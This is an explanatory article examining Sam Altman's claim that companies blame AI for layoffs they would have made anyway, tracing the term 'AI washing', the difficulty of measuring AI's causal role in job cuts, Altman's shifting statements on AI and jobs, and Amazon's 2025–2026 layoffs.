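# Sam Altman on "AI washing": do companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway?

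## What Altman said in New Delhi and what "AI washing" means

In the context of layoffs, AI washing means publicly blaming artificial intelligence for job cuts that a company would have made without it. More people began to suspect companies of this in late 2025 and early 2026, as large employers cut staff and named AI among their reasons. US employers announced over 1.2 million job cuts in 2025, the most since 2020. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted nearly 55,000 of them, or 4.5 percent, as AI-cited, as Rumage reports in *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* (2026). A cut is AI-cited if the employer names AI as a reason for it, but it is much harder to establish whether AI caused the cut.

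In February 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said publicly that some of these statements were untrue. He has conflicting interests. As Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Companies Are ‘AI Washing’ Layoffs* pointed out, OpenAI needs corporate customers to believe its product can replace people, but would rather the public did not see it as a job killer.

### The interview and the speech

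Altman spoke to CNBC-TV18, CNBC's Indian affiliate, on 19 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He said he did not know "what the exact percentage is", but that there was some AI washing, in which "people are blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do". In the same sentence he added that there was also "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs". Displacement here means losing a job because AI now does the work, or enough of it that the employer needs fewer people.

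Altman then predicted that people would find "new kinds of jobs", as they do in every technological revolution, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, an article for Fortune. But he expected "the real impact of AI doing jobs" to "begin to be palpable" in the next few years. According to Fast Company's *Even Sam Altman thinks CEOs are blaming AI for layoffs* (2026), he also expected to see more displacement ("more of the latter over time"), a remark that Capacity also quotes in part.

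Altman claimed only that there is some AI washing and some real displacement by AI. In the sentences the press printed, he named no company and gave no figure, so his remark is consistent with washing making up 5 percent of AI-cited cuts or 95 percent. His forecast is a stronger claim. He expects the effect of AI on jobs to begin to be palpable only in the next few years, which implies that it was not yet palpable in February 2026, and employment data can help test that.

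His speech to the summit on the same day was more dramatic. According to Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*, he told the audience that "on our current trajectory" OpenAI believed it might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence". He said a superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me". Current jobs "are going to get disrupted", he said, and "It'll be very hard to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI models. Angelo's quotation ends there, but Altman went on to say that outworking a GPU would be easy in some other ways, because people seem built to care about other people far more than about machines. He also allowed that OpenAI's forecast could be wrong, and he ended the passage on jobs by reassuring the audience that "We always find new and better things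 to do."

Altman was even milder in other conversations on the visit. When a reporter raised the prospect of job losses, he said AI would "definitely impact the job market" but people would find "lots of better" things to do this time. Reuters' *Altman warns of job losses, hails India’s influence at AI summit* (2026) reports that answer, though its title is much more pessimistic than what he said. He told The Indian Express that people who panicked about jobs during the Industrial Revolution "were shockingly wrong", and that "The change won't be as fast as some people in society predict", according to NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs*.

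Superintelligence could arrive within a couple of years while the job market changes slowly, if companies take much longer to reorganise around the technology than laboratories take to build it. But the speech complicates the distinction Altman drew in the interview between layoffs companies would "otherwise do" and cases of AI doing somebody's job. An employer who believed the speech would have had a reason to cut staff before any software could do their work, and such a cut fits neither category.

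### How the press retold it

Most outlets quoted the key sentence accurately but overstated it in their summaries. ITPro's *Sam Altman just said what everyone is thinking about AI layoffs* opens by saying Altman believes "a significant portion of AI layoffs" have causes other than the technology, but he said he did not know the proportion. ITPro also splits his sentence in two and says he conceded the displacement "later", which makes a single remark look like a debunking followed by a retreat. The headline of TechRadar's *Sam Altman says some companies are ‘AI washing’ by blaming unrelated layoffs* (2026) refers to "some companies", but the first paragraph refers to "many companies". Gizmodo described Altman as suggesting that AI was a scapegoat for mass layoffs in basically every sector. Rogelberg keeps to "some companies", but the Fortune headline describes Altman as "confirming" the practice,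 although he offered no case he knew of from the inside.

Reporters set figures beside Altman's remark, so readers took the two together. Fast Company began with Challenger's count of job cuts for which employers cited AI, and added that employers had announced more than 108,000 cuts for all reasons in January 2026 alone. It then named Citigroup, UPS, Amazon and Microsoft as employers that had linked AI or automation to leaner staffing. Citigroup had said AI would "reshape how work gets done". The article contrasted these examples with research that found no dip in employment across the jobs AI is most likely to disrupt, but it also reported a 13 percent fall in employment since 2022 among early-career workers in fields such as software engineering and customer service.

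Those two findings are probably compatible. Rogelberg, who cites the same 13 percent, calls it a relative decline, meaning a decline compared with other workers rather than a simple drop in numbers. It applies to young people in occupations with high AI exposure. Exposure measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or is already used for. Employment among most experienced workers held steady or grew, so a total across all ages can stay flat while entry-level hiring in a few occupations shrinks.

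Fortune republished Rogelberg's article on 3 May 2026 in an updated version with broader evidence. It cites a National Bureau of Economic Research survey in which nearly 90 percent of executives reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firms. It also cites an analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, which found no significant change between the release of ChatGPT and March 2026 in the mix of occupations or in how long people in exposed jobs stay unemployed. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, thought companies were blaming AI for lower margins and revenue that came from their failure to cope with cautious consumers and geopolitical tension. The article also gives the opposing view of the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who read a 2.7 percent rise in US productivity in 2025 as an early sign of benefits from AI. Altman could not have drawn on the data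 through March or the layoffs Snap announced in April, because they came after the interview, but they can be used to test what he said.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns displacement and is of little use for judging whether companies are AI washing. The labour market would look quiet if most of the companies blaming AI were lying, but also if all of them were telling the truth, because 55,000 jobs are too few to move the totals in an economy the size of the United States. Fast Company nevertheless took the quiet market as grounds for doubting the companies, and wrote that Altman "shares this skepticism".

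### Where the term came from

Altman did not invent the phrase, although Fortune (2026) wrote at the end of March that tech leaders including him had "coined" it. Nine days before the interview, the same magazine had published Zillman's (2026) *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’*, about companies that keep cutting jobs while profits rise. The research firm Forrester had applied the term to layoffs even earlier. Its *Predictions 2026*, issued before a webinar on 18 November, forecast that employers would quietly reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs as "AI-washing" ran into operational reality, with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages.

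The older meaning is about products. In July 2017 the research company Gartner (2017) complained that software vendors were "applying the AI label a little too indiscriminately". It called this AI washing, after greenwashing, in which firms exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are. More than 1,000 vendors then called themselves AI vendors or said their products used AI, and buyers could not tell them apart.

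The term spread from claims that misled buyers to claims that misled investors. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. The two firms agreed to pay $400,000 in penalties, according to SEC (2024). Gary Gensler, then the commission's chair, said both had told clients they were using AI in ways they were not. "Such AI washing hurts investors," he added, in a statement quoted by Funds Society.

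Rumage writes that by early 2026 the term had come to describe companies that disingenuously blame AI for job cuts and other unpopular decisions. Some writers use it more broadly. In May, a scholar of corporate sustainability writing in Fortune (2026) applied it to any company that oversells the benefits of AI while glossing over the risks. That definition would cover a large part of the industry's marketing.

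All these uses involve exaggeration, but an accuser has to prove something different when the claim is about layoffs rather than products. Delphia was accused of not using AI as it had told clients it was, and an investigator with access to the firm's systems could check that. A company that blames AI for a layoff is making a claim about cause. An investigator with full access might find a working AI system in every department and still not know whether the company would have dismissed the same number of people without it.

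### Five situations behind one explanation

"We are cutting jobs because of AI" can describe at least five different situations.

A company may cut jobs because AI now does the work. Salesforce, which sells business software, eliminated 4,000 customer support roles in 2025 and credited its own AI agents. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he needed "less heads", The Daily Upside reports. If the company's account is right, these cuts are a plain case of displacement by AI.

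In an anticipatory layoff, a company cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work later. HP has said that its AI initiatives will lead to as many as 6,000 job cuts by 2028. Some of those cuts may come before the software can do the work, but it is impossible to tell which ones from an announcement made years in advance.

A company may also cut staff to pay for AI, spending money on chips and data centres that would have gone on salaries. It need not pretend that a model has taken over the work of the people who leave. Recruiting News Network mentions that Meta reportedly planned about 8,000 job cuts while spending billions on AI infrastructure, though the timing does not prove that the cuts paid for the spending.

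A company may also cut jobs because AI has taken its customers. Chegg, an education technology firm, cut its workforce by 45 percent in October 2025 after what it called the "new realities of AI" reduced its traffic and revenue. It needed fewer people because it had less business, whether or not AI could do their jobs.

Finally, AI may play no part in the layoffs. The explanation usually suggested is overhiring, especially during the pandemic. "There was never enough demand to justify that," Manish Jain of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Rumage, adding that many firms were now happy to shed people "with AI as the façade". Fortune reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further, saying that essentially every large company is overstaffed by at least 25 percent and now has a "silver bullet excuse". Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, had a similar suspicion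 in January 2026.

Altman's words describe only the last of these situations, layoffs that companies "would otherwise do". In the other four, the company would not have made the cut if AI did not exist. A company that lays people off because it overestimates what AI will be able to do next year has made a mistake, but its belief about AI still caused the cut.

Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* defines AI washing differently, as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation", and observes that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs have no mature, vetted applications ready to fill the roles. This definition is about motive, but the test Forrester applies is whether the AI is ready. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the firm, has spent months asking companies that announce AI-driven layoffs whether they have a mature system, running at scale, that could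 do the work of the people dismissed. In IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs*, he reports that they do not, "nine out of 10 times". A company that is only cutting costs fails this test, but so does one that sincerely expects the software to arrive next spring. Read literally, the test would even fail Chegg, although AI destroyed jobs there about as directly as it can.

The table assumes that the company blames AI in every case.

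| Situation | Would the company have cut without AI? | Washing in Altman's sense? | Washing by Forrester's readiness test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the work now | No | No | No |
| Company expects AI to do the work later | No | No | Yes |
| Company cuts staff to pay for AI | No | No | Yes, if it says AI will replace the people |
| AI has taken the customers | No | No | Yes, if read literally |
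| AI plays no part | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Nine out of 10" is an estimate of how often the technology is missing, not of the share of cuts that would have happened anyway, which Altman said he did not know. That share could be far lower, depending mainly on how common anticipatory layoffs are, and they seem to be very common. In one survey that Rumage cites, 60 percent of more than 1,000 executives said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, while 2 percent had made large reductions because of AI they had put to use. If they cited AI in public, most of the first group would count as washing under Forrester's test, but not under Altman's definition as long as the executives meant what they said.

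### Why nobody can observe the true number

An invented example makes the problem concrete. A company dismisses 1,000 people and blames AI for all of them. Had AI never existed, its finances would have forced it to dismiss 700. The effect of AI on the layoff is the difference between the cuts it made and the cuts it would have made:

1,000 − 700 = 300

In Altman's sense, 70 percent of this layoff is AI washing, and the company's explanation is true of the other 300 jobs. A tally of stated reasons would put the number of jobs cut because of AI at 1,000, while a sceptical journalist who learned of the company's bad finances might put it at zero. Both would be wrong, and press releases seldom give the share of cuts that AI explains.

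Suppose AI already does the work of 100 of those 300 people, and the company dismissed the other 200 because it expects AI to do their work within a year. By the readiness test, 900 of the 1,000 cuts were made without a working system to do the jobs. The washing share therefore rises to 90 percent, even though nothing about the company has changed. Counting only displacement gives 100 jobs, a tenth of what the company announced.

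The 1,000 is a matter of record, but the 700 depends on what the same company would have decided without AI, in the same quarter and with the same debts. No one can observe that decision, because it never happened. Even an honest, well-informed chief executive can only offer an opinion about it.

The 700 also don't correspond to particular people, so nobody could list them from the personnel files. The company kept a regional office and dismissed its support staff, but without AI it might have closed the office and kept the support staff. Someone in support may then have lost a job to AI even though most of the total number of layoffs would have happened anyway.

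"Without AI" is also ambiguous. If only Chegg had gone without AI, its students would still have left for chatbots and it would still have cut jobs, so the layoff looks like one it would "otherwise do". If nobody had AI, the students would have stayed and, presumably, so would the jobs. The second reading makes more sense because Chegg's complaint was about other people's AI, but it requires a guess about a whole economy instead of one firm. Timing raises a similar difficulty. A company that would have made the same 700 cuts eighteen months later has used AI to bring them forward, and whether this counts as AI washing depends on how far ahead one looks.

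The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind has limits. A staffing plan from before the company adopted AI might show 700 planned cuts, but business conditions change between the plan and the layoff. Similar companies that made little use of AI can indicate what would have happened without it, as long as they really are similar. Later events also help. If the company soon rehires for the same roles, or moves the work to a country with lower wages, then AI was not doing that work. But rehiring cannot distinguish a company that lied about AI from one that believed in it too early, since both would advertise the same jobs again. One person Quartz interviewed about the practice thought the difficulty of proving it was part of its appeal, because AI gives executives "a reason that's difficult to disprove".

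## Altman's other statements on AI and jobs, and his stake in the question

Altman has talked publicly about AI and jobs since at least 2023, and much of what he said in New Delhi repeated earlier statements. His accusation that employers were using AI as an excuse for layoffs was newer. His record helps in judging how far to trust that accusation, because it gives some idea of how he forms his opinions and whether they change with his company's interests.

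### Before New Delhi

In June 2023 an interviewer in India asked Altman whether workers there should fear that AI would make them redundant. He replied that "every technological revolution leads to job change" and that some jobs would go away (Fortune, 2023). But he thought that tripling the efficiency of every software developer would not come close to meeting the world's demand for software. He repeated this view on a podcast in January 2025, saying "We always find new jobs" (Fortune, 2025).

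Altman's warnings grew blunter that summer. In June he wrote on his blog, in *The Gentle Singularity*, that there would be "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away", although the world would be getting much richer. In July he told a conference on bank regulation that "entire classes of jobs will go away" and entirely new ones would come, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). When a banker asked him which, he called some areas "totally, totally gone" and gave customer support as his example. In August he repeated that some classes of jobs would disappear, but said if he were graduating now he would feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history", as Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history*. By September he was "confident" that many people who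 do customer support by phone or computer would lose their jobs to AI, according to Roche (2025) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Now Claims AI Will Take Customer Service Jobs*.

Of these statements, only the prediction about customer support is specific enough to check, though Altman gave no date for it. At the bank conference he also said that "no one knows what happens next", himself included.

He was much more sceptical about predictions of entry-level job losses. At a live recording of Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast, in June 2025, a host asked Altman and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, about a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival AI company Anthropic. Amodei had said that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. Both men rejected this, and Lightcap said there was no evidence for it. Altman said that society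 has too much inertia to change so fast, and that entry-level workers would probably "do the best here" because they were the most fluent with the new tools. Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, an account of the conversation, also gives the slow spread of technology as their main reason.

### From BlackRock to Stanford

On 11 March 2026, three weeks after his New Delhi remark about "some AI washing", Altman went further. He told an infrastructure summit held by the asset manager BlackRock that almost every company making layoffs was blaming AI, "whether or not it really is about AI" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). This looks far too strong, since employers had named AI for only 4.5 percent of the cuts that Challenger counted in 2025. Altman was partly defending his industry, as he made the remark while complaining that people also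 blame data centres for higher electricity prices. He did not estimate how many of the companies were wrong to blame AI. He also warned of the threat to jobs, saying that "the next few years are going to be a painful adjustment".

Speaking by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney on 26 May, Altman said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong about this". He said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology since it launched ChatGPT in 2022, but "pretty wrong" about the social and economic consequences. He cited no employment figures, according to *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. He drew partly on his own experience. He had let an AI answer his messages, found that people cared about dealing with a human, and gone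 back to answering some himself. He no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse", but said the risk he had warned about "still may" materialise.

In July, Altman predicted that people would be busier in a world with superintelligence, according to *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a YouTube interview. In August, he said on David Senra's podcast that he had misjudged the speed of change. He had expected the software business to be "up for grabs right away" after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, but "the economy just has so much inertia", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*.

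In an October interview with Stanford's Graduate School of Business, Altman said AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, but more slowly than many expect, as Fore (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*. The headline refers to Gen Z, but Altman was complaining about MBA students, who in his view always want to do "the thing that was cool five years ago". He advised them to try something new with AI. Landymore (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman Says Gen Z Are Lame for Not Worshipping AI* that the interviewer pointed out that AI is the cool thing right now, and the audience laughed.

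None of this strictly contradicts Altman's New Delhi forecast that the effect on jobs would become "palpable" in the next few years. In Sydney he was describing what had happened so far, and an effect can be palpable without being an apocalypse. His August and October remarks put the effect later without ruling it out. But the forecast is consistent with these remarks mainly because it is so vague. Someone who planned around his March remark about a "painful adjustment" would prepare quite differently from someone who had heard only his May speech, and Altman could fairly say that both statements fit what he told CNBC-TV18.

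Altman's remarks in Sydney are harder to reconcile with what he said on Hard Fork. In Sydney, in May 2026, he was surprised that AI had not eliminated more entry-level office jobs. Eleven months earlier, on Hard Fork, he had dismissed a forecast that it would eliminate half of them, citing inertia. He may have expected heavy losses, but less than half. Or he may have formed the expectation in 2022 and 2023, as his references to ChatGPT's launch and to GPT-4 suggest, and largely given it up by mid-2025. In that case, his Sydney remarks were less of a reversal than they sounded.

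Reporters made the reversal look bigger than it was. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) contrasts the Sydney remarks with warnings from June 2025 that entry-level roles were at serious risk. It quotes Altman from that period as saying "A lot of jobs will go away", followed by his assurance that people have always been good at finding new things to do. He was therefore already offering both the warning and the reassurance a year before the supposed reversal.

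### The argument that new jobs will come

Altman's reassurance rests on the premises that past technologies created at least as much work as they destroyed, that AI is like them in the ways that matter, and that people can adapt in time.

The historical premise is the easiest to defend. Lightcap pointed out on Hard Fork that 40 percent of people worked in agriculture in 1900 and 2 percent do today. David Solomon, chief executive of Goldman Sachs, makes the same case by citing growth in US civilian employment, which Rogelberg puts at 145 percent since 1962. But these figures cover the whole workforce over decades, and total employment can grow even if some people who lose their jobs never recover. Altman concedes this, and called losing a job "extremely painful" even when society gains.

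He explains the pattern by saying that human wants are unlimited. At the bank conference he argued that an hour in a doctor's waiting room is a sign that there are too few doctors, or that they are not productive enough. Economists call a related effect the Jevons paradox: when something becomes cheaper to produce, people may buy so much more of it that producers end up using more resources, here labour, than before. Whether this saves jobs depends on a simple ratio:

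change in employment = change in output sold ÷ change in output per worker

On Hard Fork, Altman imagined a software company that makes 100 times as much product with ten times as many people and earns 30 times as much money. Each worker would produce ten times as much, and the average price would fall by 70 percent because revenue grows less than output. A hundredfold rise in the amount sold would be an extraordinary response to a 70 percent price cut, although AI may also create new uses for software. If the amount sold only tripled, with the same gain in output per worker, employment would fall to 30 percent of its old level.

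Even enormous demand protects workers only if companies need people to meet it, and that depends largely on whether AI resembles earlier technologies. Altman's own statements suggest that it may not. "I've never seen a technology revolution quite like this," he told the bankers, a few minutes before predicting that the effect on work would look somewhat like most of history. He said he knew of no precedent for the price of knowledge work falling from $10,000 to a dollar or less in a year.

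His remark about GPUs, made in New Delhi and developed at BlackRock, is a more direct objection. He said that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this balance shifts if people in many of today's jobs find it hard "to outwork a GPU". Earlier machines took over part of the work and left people to do the rest, so higher demand usually meant more hiring. An employer whose GPUs can do the whole job can buy more GPUs instead, and the same applies to any new job that AI can do. Altman offered no solution and said, "I don't think anyone knows what to do."

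His usual answer is that people care about people. He wants a human doctor even though he thinks ChatGPT is a better diagnostician than most doctors, and his experiment with the AI-written messages suggested the same preference. This probably protects some work, but he also told the bankers that he didn't mind at all having an AI answer his support call, so the preference for humans won't protect every occupation. He likes to mention that chess has never been more popular, although computers play it far better than anyone. But millions of people watching chess don't create millions of jobs for players, and by his own account, a human working with a chess program outperformed the program alone for only a few months, after which the human made it play worse.

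On whether people can adapt in time, Altman said on Hard Fork that the change would probably come faster than in previous revolutions. He expects inertia to slow it down, since companies and customers keep using the tools they know. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, fasterplease leaned towards his view because important technologies have taken a while to raise productivity. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi thought Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be.

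It would be odd to treat inertia as a permanent safeguard when OpenAI makes its money by overcoming it. Inertia also gives people time to retrain but doesn't help them decide what to retrain for. At Stanford, Altman advised some of the most employable young people in the world to start companies. Americans did file a record 5.7 million applications to start businesses in 2025, as Fore notes, though an application doesn't necessarily create a job. Lightcap had been more worried about somebody who has done routine work at one company for 30 years, and Altman's advice is of little use to that person.

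So the argument gives reasonable grounds for doubting that work will run out soon, but weaker grounds once AI can do most of the new jobs too. It also has little bearing on AI washing, because many new jobs could appear whether or not employers were honest about why they cut the old ones.

### Amodei's forecasts and the planned share listings

Amodei, who runs a similar business, made a much starker forecast. In 2025 he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment, then around 4 percent, to between 10 and 20 percent (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026 he emphasised productivity instead. He said that if AI takes over 90 percent of a job, everyone works on the remaining 10 percent, which expands until people are about ten times as productive. By the ratio above, this keeps everyone employed only if customers buy ten times as much.

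Both companies were preparing initial public offerings (IPOs) at the time, with reported valuations of about $1 trillion each. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* says the change of tone came "just in time for billion-dollar IPOs". In Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), Bob Hutchins, an AI strategy adviser, says the chief executives were talking in 2025 to the technology press, which liked bold claims. He says that in 2026 they had to win over bankers and small investors, which is hard for a company to do while predicting mass unemployment.

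The timing fits a motive tied to a listing, but it fits other explanations equally well. Public hostility to AI was growing, and the employment figures had not shown the losses that both men had talked about. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers a commercial motive that doesn't depend on a listing. He says the executives realised that it was terrible marketing to say their great new product would wreck the economy.

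The listings may well have affected tone and emphasis, but they are a poor explanation of what Altman or Amodei believes. Altman was already arguing in 2023 that AI would create new jobs, and in October 2026 he was still predicting the end of "wide swaths" of current ones. Amodei wrote in a June 2026 essay that he had meant his warnings to help policymakers prepare, and that there was still a risk of lasting unemployment. In the same week as Altman's Sydney appearance, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour "at very large scale", as reported in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). If a coming listing determined what companies say about jobs, Anthropic would have had the same reason as OpenAI to keep quiet.

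Altman has since mocked AI developers who announce that "50% of the jobs are going to go away in the next year", an exaggerated version of Amodei's forecast. He named nobody when he said this on Senra's podcast, but many took him to mean Anthropic, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*.

### How much an interested witness can add

When Altman told bankers that an AI support agent "does not make mistakes", he was speaking to potential customers of OpenAI. But the company also has reason to avoid blame for layoffs, since angry voters can obstruct data centres and demand regulation.

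Altman's two interests conflict here. When he says that companies falsely blame AI, he protects the industry's reputation but also admits that the technology is doing less of the work than employers claim. An admission against one's own interest usually deserves extra weight. His full sentence in New Delhi deserves little extra weight, though, because he added that some displacement was real, which suited OpenAI's customers just as the first half suited its public image.

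Jensen Huang also has a stake in the question, because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI runs on. He said in June 2025 that he "pretty much disagree[d] with almost everything" Amodei says (Fortune, 2025). Sellers of AI and its hardware have predicted outcomes ranging from mass unemployment to more work for everyone, so their commercial interest evidently does not determine their forecasts.

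Altman's motives would lead him to talk about AI washing whether or not it was common, so his word is weak evidence that it is. His motives don't show that it is rare, though, and he may still be right. The case for the claim depends on the work of people who do not sell AI models, such as Gownder at Forrester and Gimbel at the Yale Budget Lab, who reached similar suspicions by asking companies about their systems or studying the labour market.

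OpenAI knows which businesses pay for its models and roughly how much they use them. It could compare that with what those businesses say about their layoffs, but Altman has offered no such comparison in his reported remarks. The closest to inside evidence came from Lightcap, who said in June 2025 that OpenAI worked with "every business under the sun" and had yet to see companies replacing entry-level jobs wholesale. If he was right, employers who said then that AI was replacing their junior staff wholesale were either exaggerating or acting on what they expected it to do later.

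## Amazon's layoffs and its changing explanation

Amazon announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026. Fast Company listed it among employers that had linked AI to leaner staffing, but the link is much less clear in Amazon's own statements. Chief executive Andy Jassy forecast in June 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce, then denied four months later that AI was behind the first large round of cuts.

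### From the June memo to "It's culture"

Jassy emailed his forecast to employees on 17 June 2025. He wrote that Amazon would need "fewer people doing some of the jobs" its staff did at the time, but more people in other kinds of work (Fortune, 2025). He said the long-run net effect was hard to know, but he expected efficiency gains from AI to shrink the total corporate workforce within a few years. Amazon had already built or started work on more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications, which Jassy called a "small fraction" of what it planned (Fortune, 2025). Soon afterwards, he repeated the forecast to CNBC's Jim Cramer and added that AI was already freeing employees from rote work (Fortune, 2025).

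On 28 October, Amazon told staff that it would eliminate about 14,000 corporate roles. California Insider reported that this was about 4 percent of the company's roughly 350,000 corporate employees. In a message Amazon published the same day, Beth Galetti, who runs human resources, said the cuts continued earlier work to reduce bureaucracy and remove layers of management, and would also shift resources to the company's "biggest bets".

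Galetti mentioned AI only when explaining why Amazon was cutting jobs while business was good, a question she expected from staff. She wrote that AI was letting companies innovate much faster, and that Amazon needed fewer layers to move quickly. She presented AI as a reason to hurry, and did not claim that it was doing the work of the people who would leave. She also seems to have alluded to the June memo. "As Andy talked about earlier this year", she wrote, Amazon expected to keep hiring in some areas in 2026 while finding more "efficiency gains" in others. Jassy had used the same phrase about AI, but Galetti did not say where the gains would come from.

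Readers could easily miss the difference between AI as a reason to hurry and AI as a replacement for staff. Most people would take the CRN headline *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says ‘AI’ Innovation Reason For ‘Reducing Roles’* to mean that AI was replacing staff.

Two days after the announcement, Jassy was asked about headcount on Amazon's quarterly earnings call. He said the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least". He attributed them to culture, saying that a company that grows as fast as Amazon did for several years ends up with many more people and layers, according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He thought this could weaken employees' "ownership" of their work without anyone noticing and hold Amazon back from innovating in the AI era, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*.

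Some reporters simplified this answer too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, wrote that the dismissed employees were a poor cultural fit, although Jassy was talking about how Amazon was organised, not the employees themselves. The Axios headline leaves out "not right now, at least", the part of his answer that connects it to the June memo.

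Jassy's two statements are compatible, because in June he was forecasting the next few years and in October he was explaining one set of cuts. Galetti's message is also consistent with his denial if AI was the reason Amazon wanted to move faster and not a replacement for the 14,000 people. But Amazon's emphasis changed a great deal in two days. On Tuesday Galetti gave AI as the main reason for becoming leaner while profits were strong, and on Thursday Jassy played it down.

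### The January cuts and the smaller rounds that followed

In January 2026, Amazon announced about 16,000 more cuts. Galetti's second message, published by Amazon (2026), does not mention AI. She again wrote about layers, ownership and bureaucracy, and said that some teams had finished reorganising in October and others not until January.

Her account of a single reorganisation in two stages is plausible. Reuters had reported in October that the total might reach 30,000, according to TechRound, and the two rounds came to about that number. If Amazon had roughly settled the total by then, improvements in AI over the next three months are unlikely to explain the second round.

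Galetti also told staff that Amazon did not plan to announce broad reductions every few months. The later rounds were much smaller:

- In July, Amazon cut an undisclosed number of jobs in its artificial general intelligence (AGI) division, which builds large AI models. It said it was sharpening its focus, according to Millward (2026), in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*.
- In early October, it cut fewer than 1,000 white-collar jobs, mainly in the division that oversees its main shopping website, as Sinkewicz (2026), in *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*, reports.
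- In late October, about 250 jobs went in devices and services, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026).
- On 1 December, Amazon cut fewer than 1,000 more jobs, in Kindle, books, human resources and Amazon Business.

A spokesman said the December cuts were made because a different team structure would help Amazon deliver on its priorities, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) notes that Amazon has not said AI directly caused them, but also mentions Jassy's memo from almost eighteen months earlier. The memo has become standard background in coverage of any Amazon layoff, whatever reason the company gives. It is a particularly poor explanation for the July cuts, because the people laid off worked on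 AI themselves and Amazon said it was changing its priorities.

### Four explanations and the evidence for each

Amazon's workforce doubled during the first two years of the pandemic, from about 798,000 employees at the end of 2019 to 1.30 million at the end of 2020 and 1.61 million at the end of 2021, according to its annual reports. It fell to 1.54 million in 2022 and 1.53 million in 2023, then rose to 1.56 million in 2024. But corporate employees make up less than a quarter of the total, so these figures mostly reflect warehouse and delivery workers and cannot show how overstaffed the offices were.

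A message to staff in March 2023 is better evidence that Amazon had hired more people than it wanted to keep. Jassy wrote that most of Amazon's businesses had added a lot of people over several years and that, because the economy was uncertain, he was cutting 9,000 jobs on top of the 18,000 announced that January. It is unclear why overhiring would still have required 30,000 cuts nearly three years later. The 2023 cuts may have been too small, or managers may have rebuilt their teams afterwards. Reuters gave pandemic overhiring as part of the reason for the 2025 round, and Axios describes a surprising amount of "hiring hangover" in the technology industry that year.

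**Layers of management.** Jassy's explanation overlaps with the first, because he says the extra layers came from rapid growth. The best evidence for it is that the campaign against layers began early. In October Galetti traced it to a note Jassy posted in 2024, the year before he forecast that AI would shrink the workforce, so Amazon did not invent the problem to explain the cuts. If layers were the main reason, managers should make up an unusually large share of the people who left. Neither of Galetti's messages gives that share, so Jassy's "culture" explanation is almost as hard for outsiders to disprove as AI.

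**Spending on data centres.** Amazon's capital spending, which covers long-lasting assets such as buildings and equipment, was $128 billion in 2025. *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the company announced plans in February 2026 to spend $200 billion that year, then raised this to $220 billion in July, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive. Most of the spending is on AI, but it also covers robots and satellites. Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027, according to Wallstreetcn.

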